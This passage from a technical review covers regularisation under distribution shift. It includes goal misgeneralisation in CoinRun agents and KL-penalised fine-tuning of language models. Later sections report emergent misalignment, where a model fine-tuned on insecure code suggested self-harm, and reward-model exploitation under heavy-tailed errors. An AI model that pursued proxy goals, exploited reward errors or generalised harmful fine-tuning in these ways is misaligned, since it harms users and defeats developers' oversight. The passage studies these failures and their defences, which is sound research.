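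On CelebA, ordinary training reached its highest worst-group accuracy when the learning rate and weight decay were both large, which complicates the finding that strong penalties do harm without group DRO. Worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points across combinations of the two settings. Puli and colleagues think large values make training unstable and so stop the margins from growing. However, finding the best combination depended on group labels, and the model selected without them was 15 points worse.

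### What other methods assume about the cue

Standard regularisers sometimes fail at every setting tried. In *Predicting with High Correlation Features*, Arpit, Xiong and Socher (2019) trained networks on handwritten digits whose colours were related to the correct answer, then tested them on digits with independently chosen colours. They tried Gaussian noise, adversarial training, two penalties on the network's class scores and a penalty on the information the network keeps about its input, each combined with a small weight penalty. These networks reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on validation images coloured like the training digits, but were close to chance on the test digits.

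Arpit and colleagues' own method penalises variation in the network's early features among images of the same class, so it penalises features present in only some of those images. One network trained this way reached 96.88 per cent accuracy on the new colours. But they hand-picked this network for its performance on other digit collections, and used the shifted test images to decide when to stop training it. For the standard regularisers, they recorded the best score on the shifted images for each combination of settings. Using the test data in this way favours both, which makes the standard regularisers' failure more convincing and the new method's success less convincing. The method also assumes that the features most weakly related to the answer are the ones that will change. This would be wrong for the X-rays with handwritten annotations if the annotations predicted the diagnosis better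 than the state of the lungs did.

Adversarial training makes no explicit assumption about the cue, but its effect depends on the cue. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed a core feature and a spurious feature that each have a cluster of values for each class. Earlier work had found that adversarial training often increases reliance on the spurious feature. Wang and colleagues found that it can also reduce that reliance if each perturbation changes every coordinate by the same amount. When the spurious correlation was moderately strong, reliance fell whether the core feature was easy or fairly hard to learn, but when the correlation was very strong, reliance fell only if the core feature was easier to learn than the spurious one.

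A rough calculation shows why ease of learning matters. If the core feature's clusters lie 2 units from the boundary between the classes and the spurious feature's lie 1 unit away, a perturbation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the first distance and half of the second. The core feature then becomes relatively more useful, whereas the spurious feature would if the distances were reversed. Developers can run adversarial training without knowing the cue, but to predict whether the training will help, they need to know how strong the cue is and how easy it is to learn. Wang and colleagues tested their analysis only on artificial Gaussian data.

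A more direct approach is to penalise the use of the background. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, report that a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds was 98 per cent accurate on normal images and 41 per cent accurate when the background was misleading. Their method divides the image into regions and calculates how much each one favours the correct class over a competing class. It then uses a mask to separate the object from its surroundings. For two classes, the loss is

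log(1 + exp(−object + |context|))

Here "object" is the total contribution of the object's regions, and |context| is the sum of the absolute values of the other regions' contributions. If the object contributes 2 and the background contributes 3, both in favour of the correct class, the ordinary training loss is log(1 + e^−5), or about 0.007. The new loss is log(1 + e), or about 1.31. If the background contributes nothing, the new loss falls to 0.13. Training with the new loss therefore reduces the background's influence even when the background supports the correct class.

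Setpal and Liu report consistent improvements on Waterbirds and several other datasets. Their method doesn't require group labels or knowing which background goes with which bird, and an existing segmentation model can supply approximate masks. But someone must still decide that the misleading cue lies outside the object. For example, a mask around the whole face would not stop a model trained on CelebA from using gender to predict hair colour.

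### When the background is useful

Removing the influence of the surroundings is not always desirable. Madras and Zemel (2021) point out in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* that people often find context useful, and that what counts as an unusual context depends on the information a benchmark's designers choose. Waterbirds uses a single rule, treating a context as unusual when the background disagrees with the bird. Madras and Zemel applied two other rules to everyday photographs. One treats a picture of the inside of an aeroplane as unusual because no sky is visible, while the other compares the overall scene with typical aeroplane pictures. They found that the choice of rule can change the conclusions of a comparison between methods.

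*Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives a case in which ignoring a feature would be dangerous. An autonomous car should not follow the car in the next lane through a red light. But if that car brakes at a pedestrian crossing, there may be a pedestrian whom the autonomous car's sensors cannot detect. No fixed penalty on using the neighbouring car's speed is right in both situations, because a strong penalty would remove this warning and a weak one would leave the autonomous car liable to copy its neighbour through a red light.

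Their solution is to have people mark which features matter in a small part of the training data. One model learns to predict the relevant features for each situation, and a second learns to make decisions without depending on the irrelevant ones. Ghosal and colleagues report gains of about 15 per cent on simulated control tasks, 6 per cent on image classification and 5 per cent on recorded driving data. People need more detailed knowledge to mark the data than to list spurious cues, because they have to know when each feature is reliable. The method is also not designed for contexts missing from the training data, such as a new kind of junction where the neighbouring car's speed has a different meaning.

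## A game agent that reaches new levels but pursues the wrong object

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A spurious cue can affect what the agent pursues as well as what it recognises. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents did almost as well on levels they had never played as on their training levels, provided they had trained on enough of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels, and these agents ran past the coin when it was in a new place.

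The character starts at the far left of a CoinRun level and the coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited.

### Success on new levels

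Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on a fresh level in every episode, then tested the agents on other levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by two of their networks.

| Training levels | Three-layer network: training / new levels | Deeper network: training / new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 |
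| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 99.2 / 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 / 75.6 | 97.8 / 90.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed on a third of new levels. The deeper network, when trained on 16,000 levels, did almost as well on new levels as on the training levels.

Cobbe and colleagues then compared regularisers on the deeper network with 500 training levels. A weight penalty worked best at a strength λ of 0.0001, and dropout worked best when it switched off a tenth of the neurons. Both reduced the gap between training levels and new ones, but dropout helped less, even though its agents trained for twice as long. Batch normalisation also helped, as did augmentation that covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours. Combining these two with the weight penalty was only slightly better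 than using one of them alone. Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any other method. Cobbe and colleagues report the success rates only in graphs.

Dropout may be less suited to agents than to image classifiers because an agent's actions determine what data it collects. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* that noise inside the network can cause a bad action that ends the episode early, so the agent never sees the later rewards. They recommend switching the noise off while the agent plays and using it only in part of the training update.

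New levels from the same generator are a mild test of robustness. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained CoinRun agents on a single level, then tested them on that level with only the background style changed. They took the settings for dropout and the weight penalty from Cobbe and colleagues. The success rates below are averages over three runs, with standard deviations.

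| Method | Success on unseen backgrounds, per cent |
|---|---|
| No added regularisation | 34.6 ± 4.5 |
| Dropout | 25.3 ± 12.0 |
| Weight penalty | 34.1 ± 5.4 |
| Batch normalisation | 31.5 ± 13.1 |
| Random coloured rectangles | 41.9 ± 5.5 |
| Random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation | 43.1 ± 1.4 |
| Random network layer with a consistency penalty | 78.1 ± 3.5 |

The three standard regularisers did not help. Lee and colleagues' own method passes the image through a layer whose weights they redraw at random at every iteration. This changes colours and textures but leaves the layout recognisable. The method also penalises changes in the agent's internal features when the image changes. It works well, but its designers knew that the test would change the game's appearance. A single training level is also an extreme case, so these results do not contradict the benefits that Cobbe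 and colleagues found with 500 training levels.

### What happened when the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, they put the coin at a random accessible place in each level. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way, also on 100,000 levels, collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. This is weak evidence that the agent pursued the coin, because the coin often lies on the character's route and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The difference of 3.63 points could be due to the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In a similar comparison by Langosco and colleagues, agents missed a visible coin somewhat less often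 than one they could not see, so the coin may have had a small influence.

When the coin's position was random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and more randomisation helped further. Preventing goal misgeneralisation does not appear to require a wide range of positions either. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

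Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agents were trying to run right or to reach the end wall, since both goals produce the same behaviour in ordinary levels. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which an agent reached it, the agent kept going through. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

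The agents used little regularisation. The published settings include an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choice of actions somewhat random, but no weight penalty, dropout, augmentation or batch normalisation. The bonus was 0.01, the same as in Cobbe and colleagues' baseline agents. The experiment therefore shows that training on many varied levels is not enough to make an agent pursue the coin, but it does not directly test whether the regularisers that helped on new levels would have changed the result.

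### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent still acts capably under new conditions, but it earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or acts aimlessly. Goal misgeneralisation can be more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about bad outcomes that an incompetent one would reach only by accident.

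Their formal definition compares how probable the agent's path is under two explanations. One explanation averages over agents that pursue various goals, and the other over fixed rules for reacting to the immediate surroundings. If the reward is low but the first explanation is more probable, the case counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, the calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old position and 0.07 for a mostly random path. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the diagnosis for CoinRun is based on watching what the agents do.

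The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different changes. New levels rearrange platforms and obstacles, which varied throughout training, so an agent needs a general skill to cope with them. But the coin was always at the end of the level in training, so reaching the end and reaching the coin were the same event and earned the same reward. Ordinary new levels also put the coin at the end, so an agent that ignores it could score 98 per cent on Cobbe and colleagues' test.

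Moving the coin is a covariate shift, since the rule for earning reward stays the same. But training on more levels with the coin in its usual place cannot prepare an agent for it. Cobbe and colleagues had almost eliminated overfitting with 16,000 levels, and the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 still pursued the wrong object.

### Whether a regulariser could choose the coin

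Suppose that running right and seeking the coin both give a training loss of 0.10, and that the regularising penalty is 10 for running right and 12 for seeking the coin. The totals are 0.10 + 10λ and 0.10 + 12λ. Running right has the lower total at every positive λ, so tuning λ cannot help. A different penalty might favour seeking the coin, but we could not tell whether it had from scores on ordinary levels.

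Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback. Running right is probably simpler, and if so, a penalty on complexity could make the problem worse. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that many training strategies risk goal misgeneralisation when the training environment is ambiguous between goals. Such an agent may still pursue the right goal, since a regulariser can favour that goal if its designer's assumptions happen to suit the task.

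Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how much depends on those assumptions. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. A regulariser that randomised colours would probably have made the agent favour the line. But training never specified whether colour or shape mattered, so only the designer could say which choice was right.

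These preferences also vary between tasks. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Their agents tended to follow shape more than colour, unlike the agent that chose the yellow gem. Preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal. If the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the result. These findings are a reason to vary the goal's position from the start of training, although Brown and Young varied the goal object rather than its position.

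Alternatively, the agent can keep several hypotheses about its goal until new conditions distinguish between them. *CoinRun* describes such an agent, which correctly pursued the moved coin. It received no reward information from the test levels but continued to learn on them, so it had access to the shift. An agent can also ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a CoinRun agent asked an expert for an action when it was unusually unsure of its own. It always did better than the same agent without help, even when it asked rarely. But it tended to ask only after making a mistake, and the expert had trained on levels with moved coins.

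### Training on the levels with the largest regret

The best reply uses an adversary to find the levels that separate the two goals. Regret on a level is

return of the best policy on that level − return of the agent's policy

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and the return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret on any level is smallest. It resembles robust regression, with the set of possible levels as the uncertainty set. Regret is a better measure than return for this purpose because an adversary that minimised return could simply choose unsolvable levels. On those, every policy has zero regret.

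In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching some cheese, which is in the top-left corner in 99 per cent of training levels. Ignoring the time taken, a policy that always goes to the corner has an average return of at least 0.99, compared with 1 for the best policy. If training can end with any policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the best, it may end with this one, which fails when the cheese is usually elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists if the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one is no larger than the training tolerance (0.02 in this example).

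Minimax-regret training rules out this failure. If the agent can observe which level it is on, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 on each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. The mouse that ignores the cheese has a regret of up to 1 on levels with the cheese elsewhere, so the adversary would select those levels for training until the mouse learned to find the cheese.

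Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this on three maze games. In two of the games, ordinary training produced goal misgeneralisation until about 10 per cent of the levels separated the goals. In the third, the threshold was about 1 per cent. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method they tried succeeded at 1 per cent, and some succeeded with less. The strongest method combined exact regret calculations with ACCEL, an algorithm that also edits levels to make similar ones. It was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001 per cent.

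Exact regret is rarely available, because computing it requires knowing the best possible return. A practical estimate instead uses the highest return the agent has achieved on a level. If an agent averages 1 on a level where its record is 1.2 and the best possible return is 3, the estimated regret is 0.2 but the true regret is 2. Underestimating regret in this way seems to have caused a failure in the game Keys and Chests, which rewards opening chests. In most training levels chests were plentiful and keys scarce, while in the test the reverse was true, so an agent that had learned to hoard keys wasted time. With the practical estimate, ACCEL did worse there than ordinary training.

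Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, in *No Regrets*, found that the approximations of regret used in practice do not correlate with true regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also finds existing estimates inadequate for identifying the most difficult levels, and reports substantial improvements with a new one. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that even with a good estimate, learning can stagnate when the adversary keeps choosing levels on which regret cannot fall further, though the agent could still improve on others.

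This approach comes closer than a weight penalty to what Ashmore and colleagues hoped for, because the engineer doesn't need to know which substitute goal the agent might learn. But the engineer must supply a simulator that can produce levels distinguishing the goals, and a reward that is correct on those levels. ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even when none of the original training levels distinguished the goals, provided that its edits could create some that did. If the simulator can only put the cheese in the corner, an agent that always goes to the corner has no regret on any level, so the adversary can't find a level that exposes the wrong goal.

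## Fine-tuned models kept close to their starting point

Developers often start with a model pretrained on a huge, varied collection of images or text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. The most common regulariser at this stage penalises departures from the pretrained model, because that model may cope with conditions missing from the smaller set. This penalty relies on the pretrained model being good, unlike an ordinary weight penalty, which favours small weights whatever the model has learned before.

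### Distance penalties and averaged weights

The simplest version measures movement in the weights. If θ₀ is the list of pretrained weights and θ the current list, training minimises

training loss + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Experiments on image models show that moving away from the pretrained weights can do harm. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, with linear probing, which trains only the final layer. Averaged over ten datasets, full fine-tuning was more accurate on ordinary test images (85 per cent against 83) but less accurate on shifted images (59 per cent against 66).

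A model with two inputs illustrates their explanation. Suppose that the correct answer is 3x₁ + 4x₂ and that the pretrained network computes one feature, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Multiplying this feature by 5 gives the right answer everywhere. In the fine-tuning examples, however, x₂ is always zero. Linear probing can change only the multiplier, and it arrives at 5, because 5 × 0.6 = 3. Full fine-tuning changes both the multiplier and the 0.6. If the multiplier starts at zero and training takes very small steps, the multiplier ends at about 1.68 and the 0.6 becomes about 1.78. Their product is 3, so the model fits every training example. But the 0.8 stays the same because x₂ is always zero in training, so the model now computes 3x₁ + 1.34x₂.

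Early stopping doesn't help. During training, the multiplier rises from 0 to 1.68 and the weight on x₂ therefore rises from 0 to 1.34, never coming near 4. Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. A penalty on changes to the feature solves the problem here if the multiplier can move freely, because the solution with a multiplier of 5 has no training loss and no penalty. This works only because the pretrained feature was right about x₂, since the penalty would also have preserved a mistake in the feature.

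Kumar and colleagues recommend training the final layer first and then fine-tuning the whole model. The final layer then needs little further change, so the pretrained features change much less. Compared with full fine-tuning, this raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point on ordinary images and 10 on shifted ones. When the pretrained features were weaker or the shift was small, full fine-tuning could do better than linear probing, which trains only the final layer.

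Another option is to fine-tune as usual and then average the old and new weights. In a simple case this is the same as a distance penalty. If the training loss is (θ − θ₁)² for a single weight, the penalised optimum is (θ₁ + λθ₀)/(1 + λ), which is the midpoint when λ = 1. Losses in deep networks are more complicated, so the match is only rough. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, used averaging in a method called WiSE-FT. The final weights are

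(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where θ₁ is the fine-tuned list and α lies between 0 and 1.

They worked mainly with CLIP, which can classify a photograph without fine-tuning by matching it to captions such as "a photo of a lemon". The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after CLIP's developers trained a new final layer on ImageNet.

| Test images | Original CLIP | New final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 |
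| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 |
| Sketches | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| ObjectNet | 70.0 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 |

Accuracy rose on ImageNet and its close copy, ImageNetV2, but fell on the other four test sets. CLIP lost much of its effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift above what its accuracy without shift predicts. Freezing the features did not prevent this loss, because the new layer replaced a caption-based classifier that had worked well on unfamiliar images.

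With α = 0.5, WiSE-FT improved average accuracy on the five shifted sets by 4 to 6 points over earlier work and raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. It also did better than regularising during fine-tuning or stopping fine-tuning at various points. On six further shifts, including satellite images from other regions and wildlife photographs from new cameras, it was 1.7 to 23.2 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model, and it lost at most 0.3 points on unshifted images.

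Wortsman and colleagues found that they could not use accuracy on the fine-tuning distribution to choose the best settings for shifted images. DomainBed showed the same difficulty with choosing λ. They therefore fixed α at 0.5, which was close to the best value in most of their experiments. They learned this from shifted test sets, but the same value worked for such different shifts that it is a reasonable default for an unforeseen one.

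### The KL objective and its limit

The distance between two lists of weights is a poor guide to how differently two language models write, so developers usually penalise changes in the output. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model, known as the reference, produces response y, and let π(y) be the probability after fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the consistency penalty for noisy images also used, is

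KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all possible responses. If two equally likely responses become 90 and 10 per cent likely, for example, it is about 0.37.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer. They then fine-tune the language model to maximise

average reward − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where β does the same job as λ. The best possible π has a simple formula. Write r(y) for the reward of response y and define

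π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π = π*. Fine-tuning therefore multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

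This gives a limit on how far any response can rise. If every reward lies between 0 and R, each factor exp(r(y)/β) is at least 1, so Z is at least 1 as well. No factor exceeds exp(R/β). Hence

π*(y) ≤ π₀(y) exp(R/β)

If a harmful response has a reference probability of 0.0001 and R = 1, its probability cannot exceed about 0.00027 when β = 1, or about 0.015 when β = 0.2. When β = 0.1, the formula gives 2.2, which sets no limit because probabilities never exceed 1.

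The actual rise depends on the rewards that other responses get. With β = 0.1, if the harmful response gets a reward of 1 and all others get 0, its probability rises to about 0.69. If responses that make up half of the reference model's output also get a reward of 1, it rises only to 0.0002. The penalty is therefore weakest when the reward model scores a rare response high and all the common ones low. A large β prevents the large rise, but it limits a rare response just as much when that response is correct.

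### Prompts outside the training set

The derivation applies to one prompt at a time, and developers compute the penalty on the training prompts. The penalty does not limit what the model does with other prompts, although the same weights produce the responses to all of them.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with log-odds of −4.6 + wx, where w is a weight that starts at zero and x describes the prompt. At the start, the probability of the harmful answer is 1 per cent for every prompt. If training prompts have x = 1 and fine-tuning raises w to 1, the probability on those prompts rises to 2.7 per cent. The KL divergence there is only about 0.01, so the penalty barely increases. On a prompt with x = 5, the same change in w raises the probability to 60 per cent.

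### Defences against emergent misalignment

Language models can fail in a similar way. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples causes bad behaviour across many subjects. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model trained on code with hidden security flaws suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question.

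They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Another model then judged its answers to questions unrelated to the training data. Without any defence, 4.0 per cent of the answers were misaligned after training on code, and between 19.8 and 26.3 per cent after training on the advice sets. The original model's rate was 0.08 per cent.

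Kaczér and colleagues tested several defences that act during training:

- a KL penalty with λ = 0.1, computed on the training examples
- a penalty on the squared distance between the old and new models' internal features
- persona vectors, which add an "evil" direction to the model's internal signals during training, so that the weights need not move that way themselves
- inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant
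- mixing in 5 per cent of safe examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models predicted them much worse than an aligned model did

They also measured how much the defences interfered with learning. A customer may have a legitimate reason to teach unusual behaviour, so a good defence should let the model learn its narrow task, even a bad one. The test tasks included questions in Faroese and arithmetic with swapped operators, in which "+" means multiplication and "×" means addition. The table gives percentages. Its two columns of misaligned answers are averages over the four harmful datasets, calculated from the published figures.

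| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the training domain | Swapped arithmetic correct | Faroese answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 29.4 | 39.5 |
| Persona vectors | 0.8 | 22.8 | 34.9 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 43.0 |
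| Selected safe examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 36.1 | 40.3 |

The KL penalty removed more than nine-tenths of the broad misalignment, even though it was measured only within the training domain. It also roughly halved the narrow misbehaviour, so part of its success may come from the model learning less overall. It prevented the model from learning swapped arithmetic at all, presumably because the original model gave the required answers very low probability. It did no harm on Faroese, which Kaczér and colleagues consider the more realistic test. The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect on either kind of misalignment at any strength tried, so it may have been too weak.

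The right λ varied between datasets. On insecure code, λ = 0.03 cut broad misalignment from 4.0 to 0.5 per cent and left the narrow task almost intact. On legal advice, the same value cut it only from 25.3 to 18.4 per cent. Raising λ to 0.3 cut it to 0.04, but the model learned almost none of the legal task. In a separate test of reinforcement learning on school mathematics, training without a penalty raised accuracy from 66 to 91 per cent. With a penalty of β = 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, accuracy was 88, 78 and 61 per cent.

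Kaczér and colleagues chose λ by checking how much broad misalignment remained, so they tuned the penalty on the failure it was meant to prevent. The safe examples come closer to a test of an unanticipated shift, because selecting them worked even though none of the misaligned models used to select them had trained on the dataset under test. The designers of this defence still knew that they were looking for misalignment, however. It also interfered least with learning.

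Fine-tuning may cause general misalignment because this takes a smaller change to a model's weights than misalignment in one domain only, an explanation Kaczér and colleagues attribute to Soligo and co-workers. If so, a penalty on distance from the starting weights could favour broad misalignment over narrow misalignment, much as simplicity bias can lead a classifier to rely on a misleading background instead of the bird in front of it. The same work found that a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but that a small amount of later training without the penalty brought it back.

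The rates are uncertain. Those in the table come from single runs, and Kaczér and colleagues report both 2.2 and 3.0 per cent for the KL penalty at the same strength on legal advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that the effect is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a difference in response length largely explained why a few good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially shifts the measured rates for identical answers. The large gap between the KL penalty and no defence is probably real, but the ranking of the best defences may be unreliable.

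### KL divergence and forgetting

A fine-tuned model with a small KL divergence from its starting point on training prompts often changes little on other prompts, though this is not guaranteed. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model learns a new task. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. They trained some models to copy supplied answers and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement-trained models kept far more of their performance on unrelated benchmarks.

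The KL divergence between the old and new models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much the models forgot. A fitted curve explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96 per cent in a small network that gradually forgot how to recognise clothing as it learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. In the small network, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58 per cent. This is a reason to prefer penalising changes in outputs to penalising distance between weights, at least for keeping old skills.

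The odd-and-even task also shows why reinforcement learning stays close to the original network. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the original network gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.1 and the odd digits 0.4 between them. Any even answer earns the reward. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and strengthens the successful ones, so the probabilities tend towards 0.83 for "4" and 0.17 for "8". The KL divergence of this solution from the original is 0.51. A network trained on supplied labels to answer "8" every time is equally accurate, but its divergence is 2.3. The closer solution is also the limit of the exp(reward/β) formula as β approaches zero.

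Shenfeld and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning reaches the successful solution closest to the starting model when rewards are 0 or 1 and the set of possible models is convex, though neural networks do not generally meet the convexity condition. The theorem uses the same direction of KL as the penalty, but the reverse, KL(π₀‖π), predicted forgetting best. The theorem's version did nearly as well in the small network, at 93 per cent. They also computed the labels that would solve the task with the smallest divergence, and a network trained on those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

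This is good evidence that keeping a fine-tuned model close to the original in KL divergence preserves what the original could already do. Staying close does not make the model better than the original at anything else, so if the original fails under a distribution shift, a fine-tuned model close to it will probably fail too.

### Rewards with extreme errors

The limit of exp(R/β) applies only if the reward has a maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the case where it has none. The paper writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the real usefulness of a response and X is the reward model's error. Fine-tuning changes which responses the reward model scores, so the reward model also undergoes a distribution shift. The KL penalty is meant to keep that shift small enough for the scores to stay accurate.

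The outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that the reference model's responses receive a reward above t with probability 1/t². A new model could copy the reference model except that it produces such responses with probability 10/t. These responses alone contribute at least 10 to the average reward. The KL divergence is about 0.08 at t = 1,000 and about 0.00015 at t = 1,000,000. The average reward can therefore rise by any amount with almost no penalty. If the reference model's probability were e^−t instead, the same gain would require a divergence of nearly 10.

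In the heavy-tailed case, Z in the formula for π* is infinite for every β, so no best model exists. Kwa and colleagues proved that, if the error is heavy-tailed and usefulness is not, some models earn arbitrarily high reward while having a KL divergence from the original model near zero and being no more useful than it. If error and usefulness are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, the optimal model's usefulness grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice.

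Their tests on two open reward models were mostly reassuring. Rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for text with unusually high reward, but using the best example they found in 1 per cent of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13.35. Developers can also rule out the failure by capping the reward. But a cap does not make the reward correct, and if β is small, the bound it gives may still allow a rare, overrated response to become common.

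### When regularisation favours a general solution

A theorem from 2026 sets out conditions under which regularisation does lead a model away from a shortcut. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, developed it to explain why language models trained to reason at greater length can improve on unfamiliar problems after they have stopped improving on familiar ones. They split the model's output into g + h, where g comes from a general mechanism and h from a shortcut. Training minimises

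error on the training distribution + R_G(g) + R_H(h)

where R_G and R_H are the penalties on the two parts. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The general part transfers. Its error on the shifted distribution is at most γ times its error on the training distribution, and at least 1/γ times it.
- The shortcut fails after the shift. It cannot fill in what the general part gets wrong there, beyond a constant factor C.
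- The penalty controls the shortcut. The average of h² on either distribution is at most a·R_H(h).
- The penalty is lenient towards the general part, so that the best general solution has a penalty of at most ρ.

If ε is the lowest training error that the general part can reach alone, the trained model's squared error after the shift lies between

(C/γ)ε and (4γ + 4γa + 2a)(ε + ρ)

The upper limit follows from comparing the trained model with the best purely general one, whose objective is at most ε + ρ. The trained model's objective can be no higher, so its training error and shortcut penalty are each at most ε + ρ. The third assumption then keeps h small on both distributions, so g alone must fit the training data fairly well. By the first assumption, g must also fit the shifted data fairly well.

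Xue and colleagues give an example in which an input has eight values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is twice the second value. The first value is +1 in all 128 training inputs and −1 after the shift. A shortcut is to memorise an answer for each training input and return 0 for any other. With a penalty strength of 0.00001, the penalty for memorising is 128 × 2² × 0.00001, or about 0.005.

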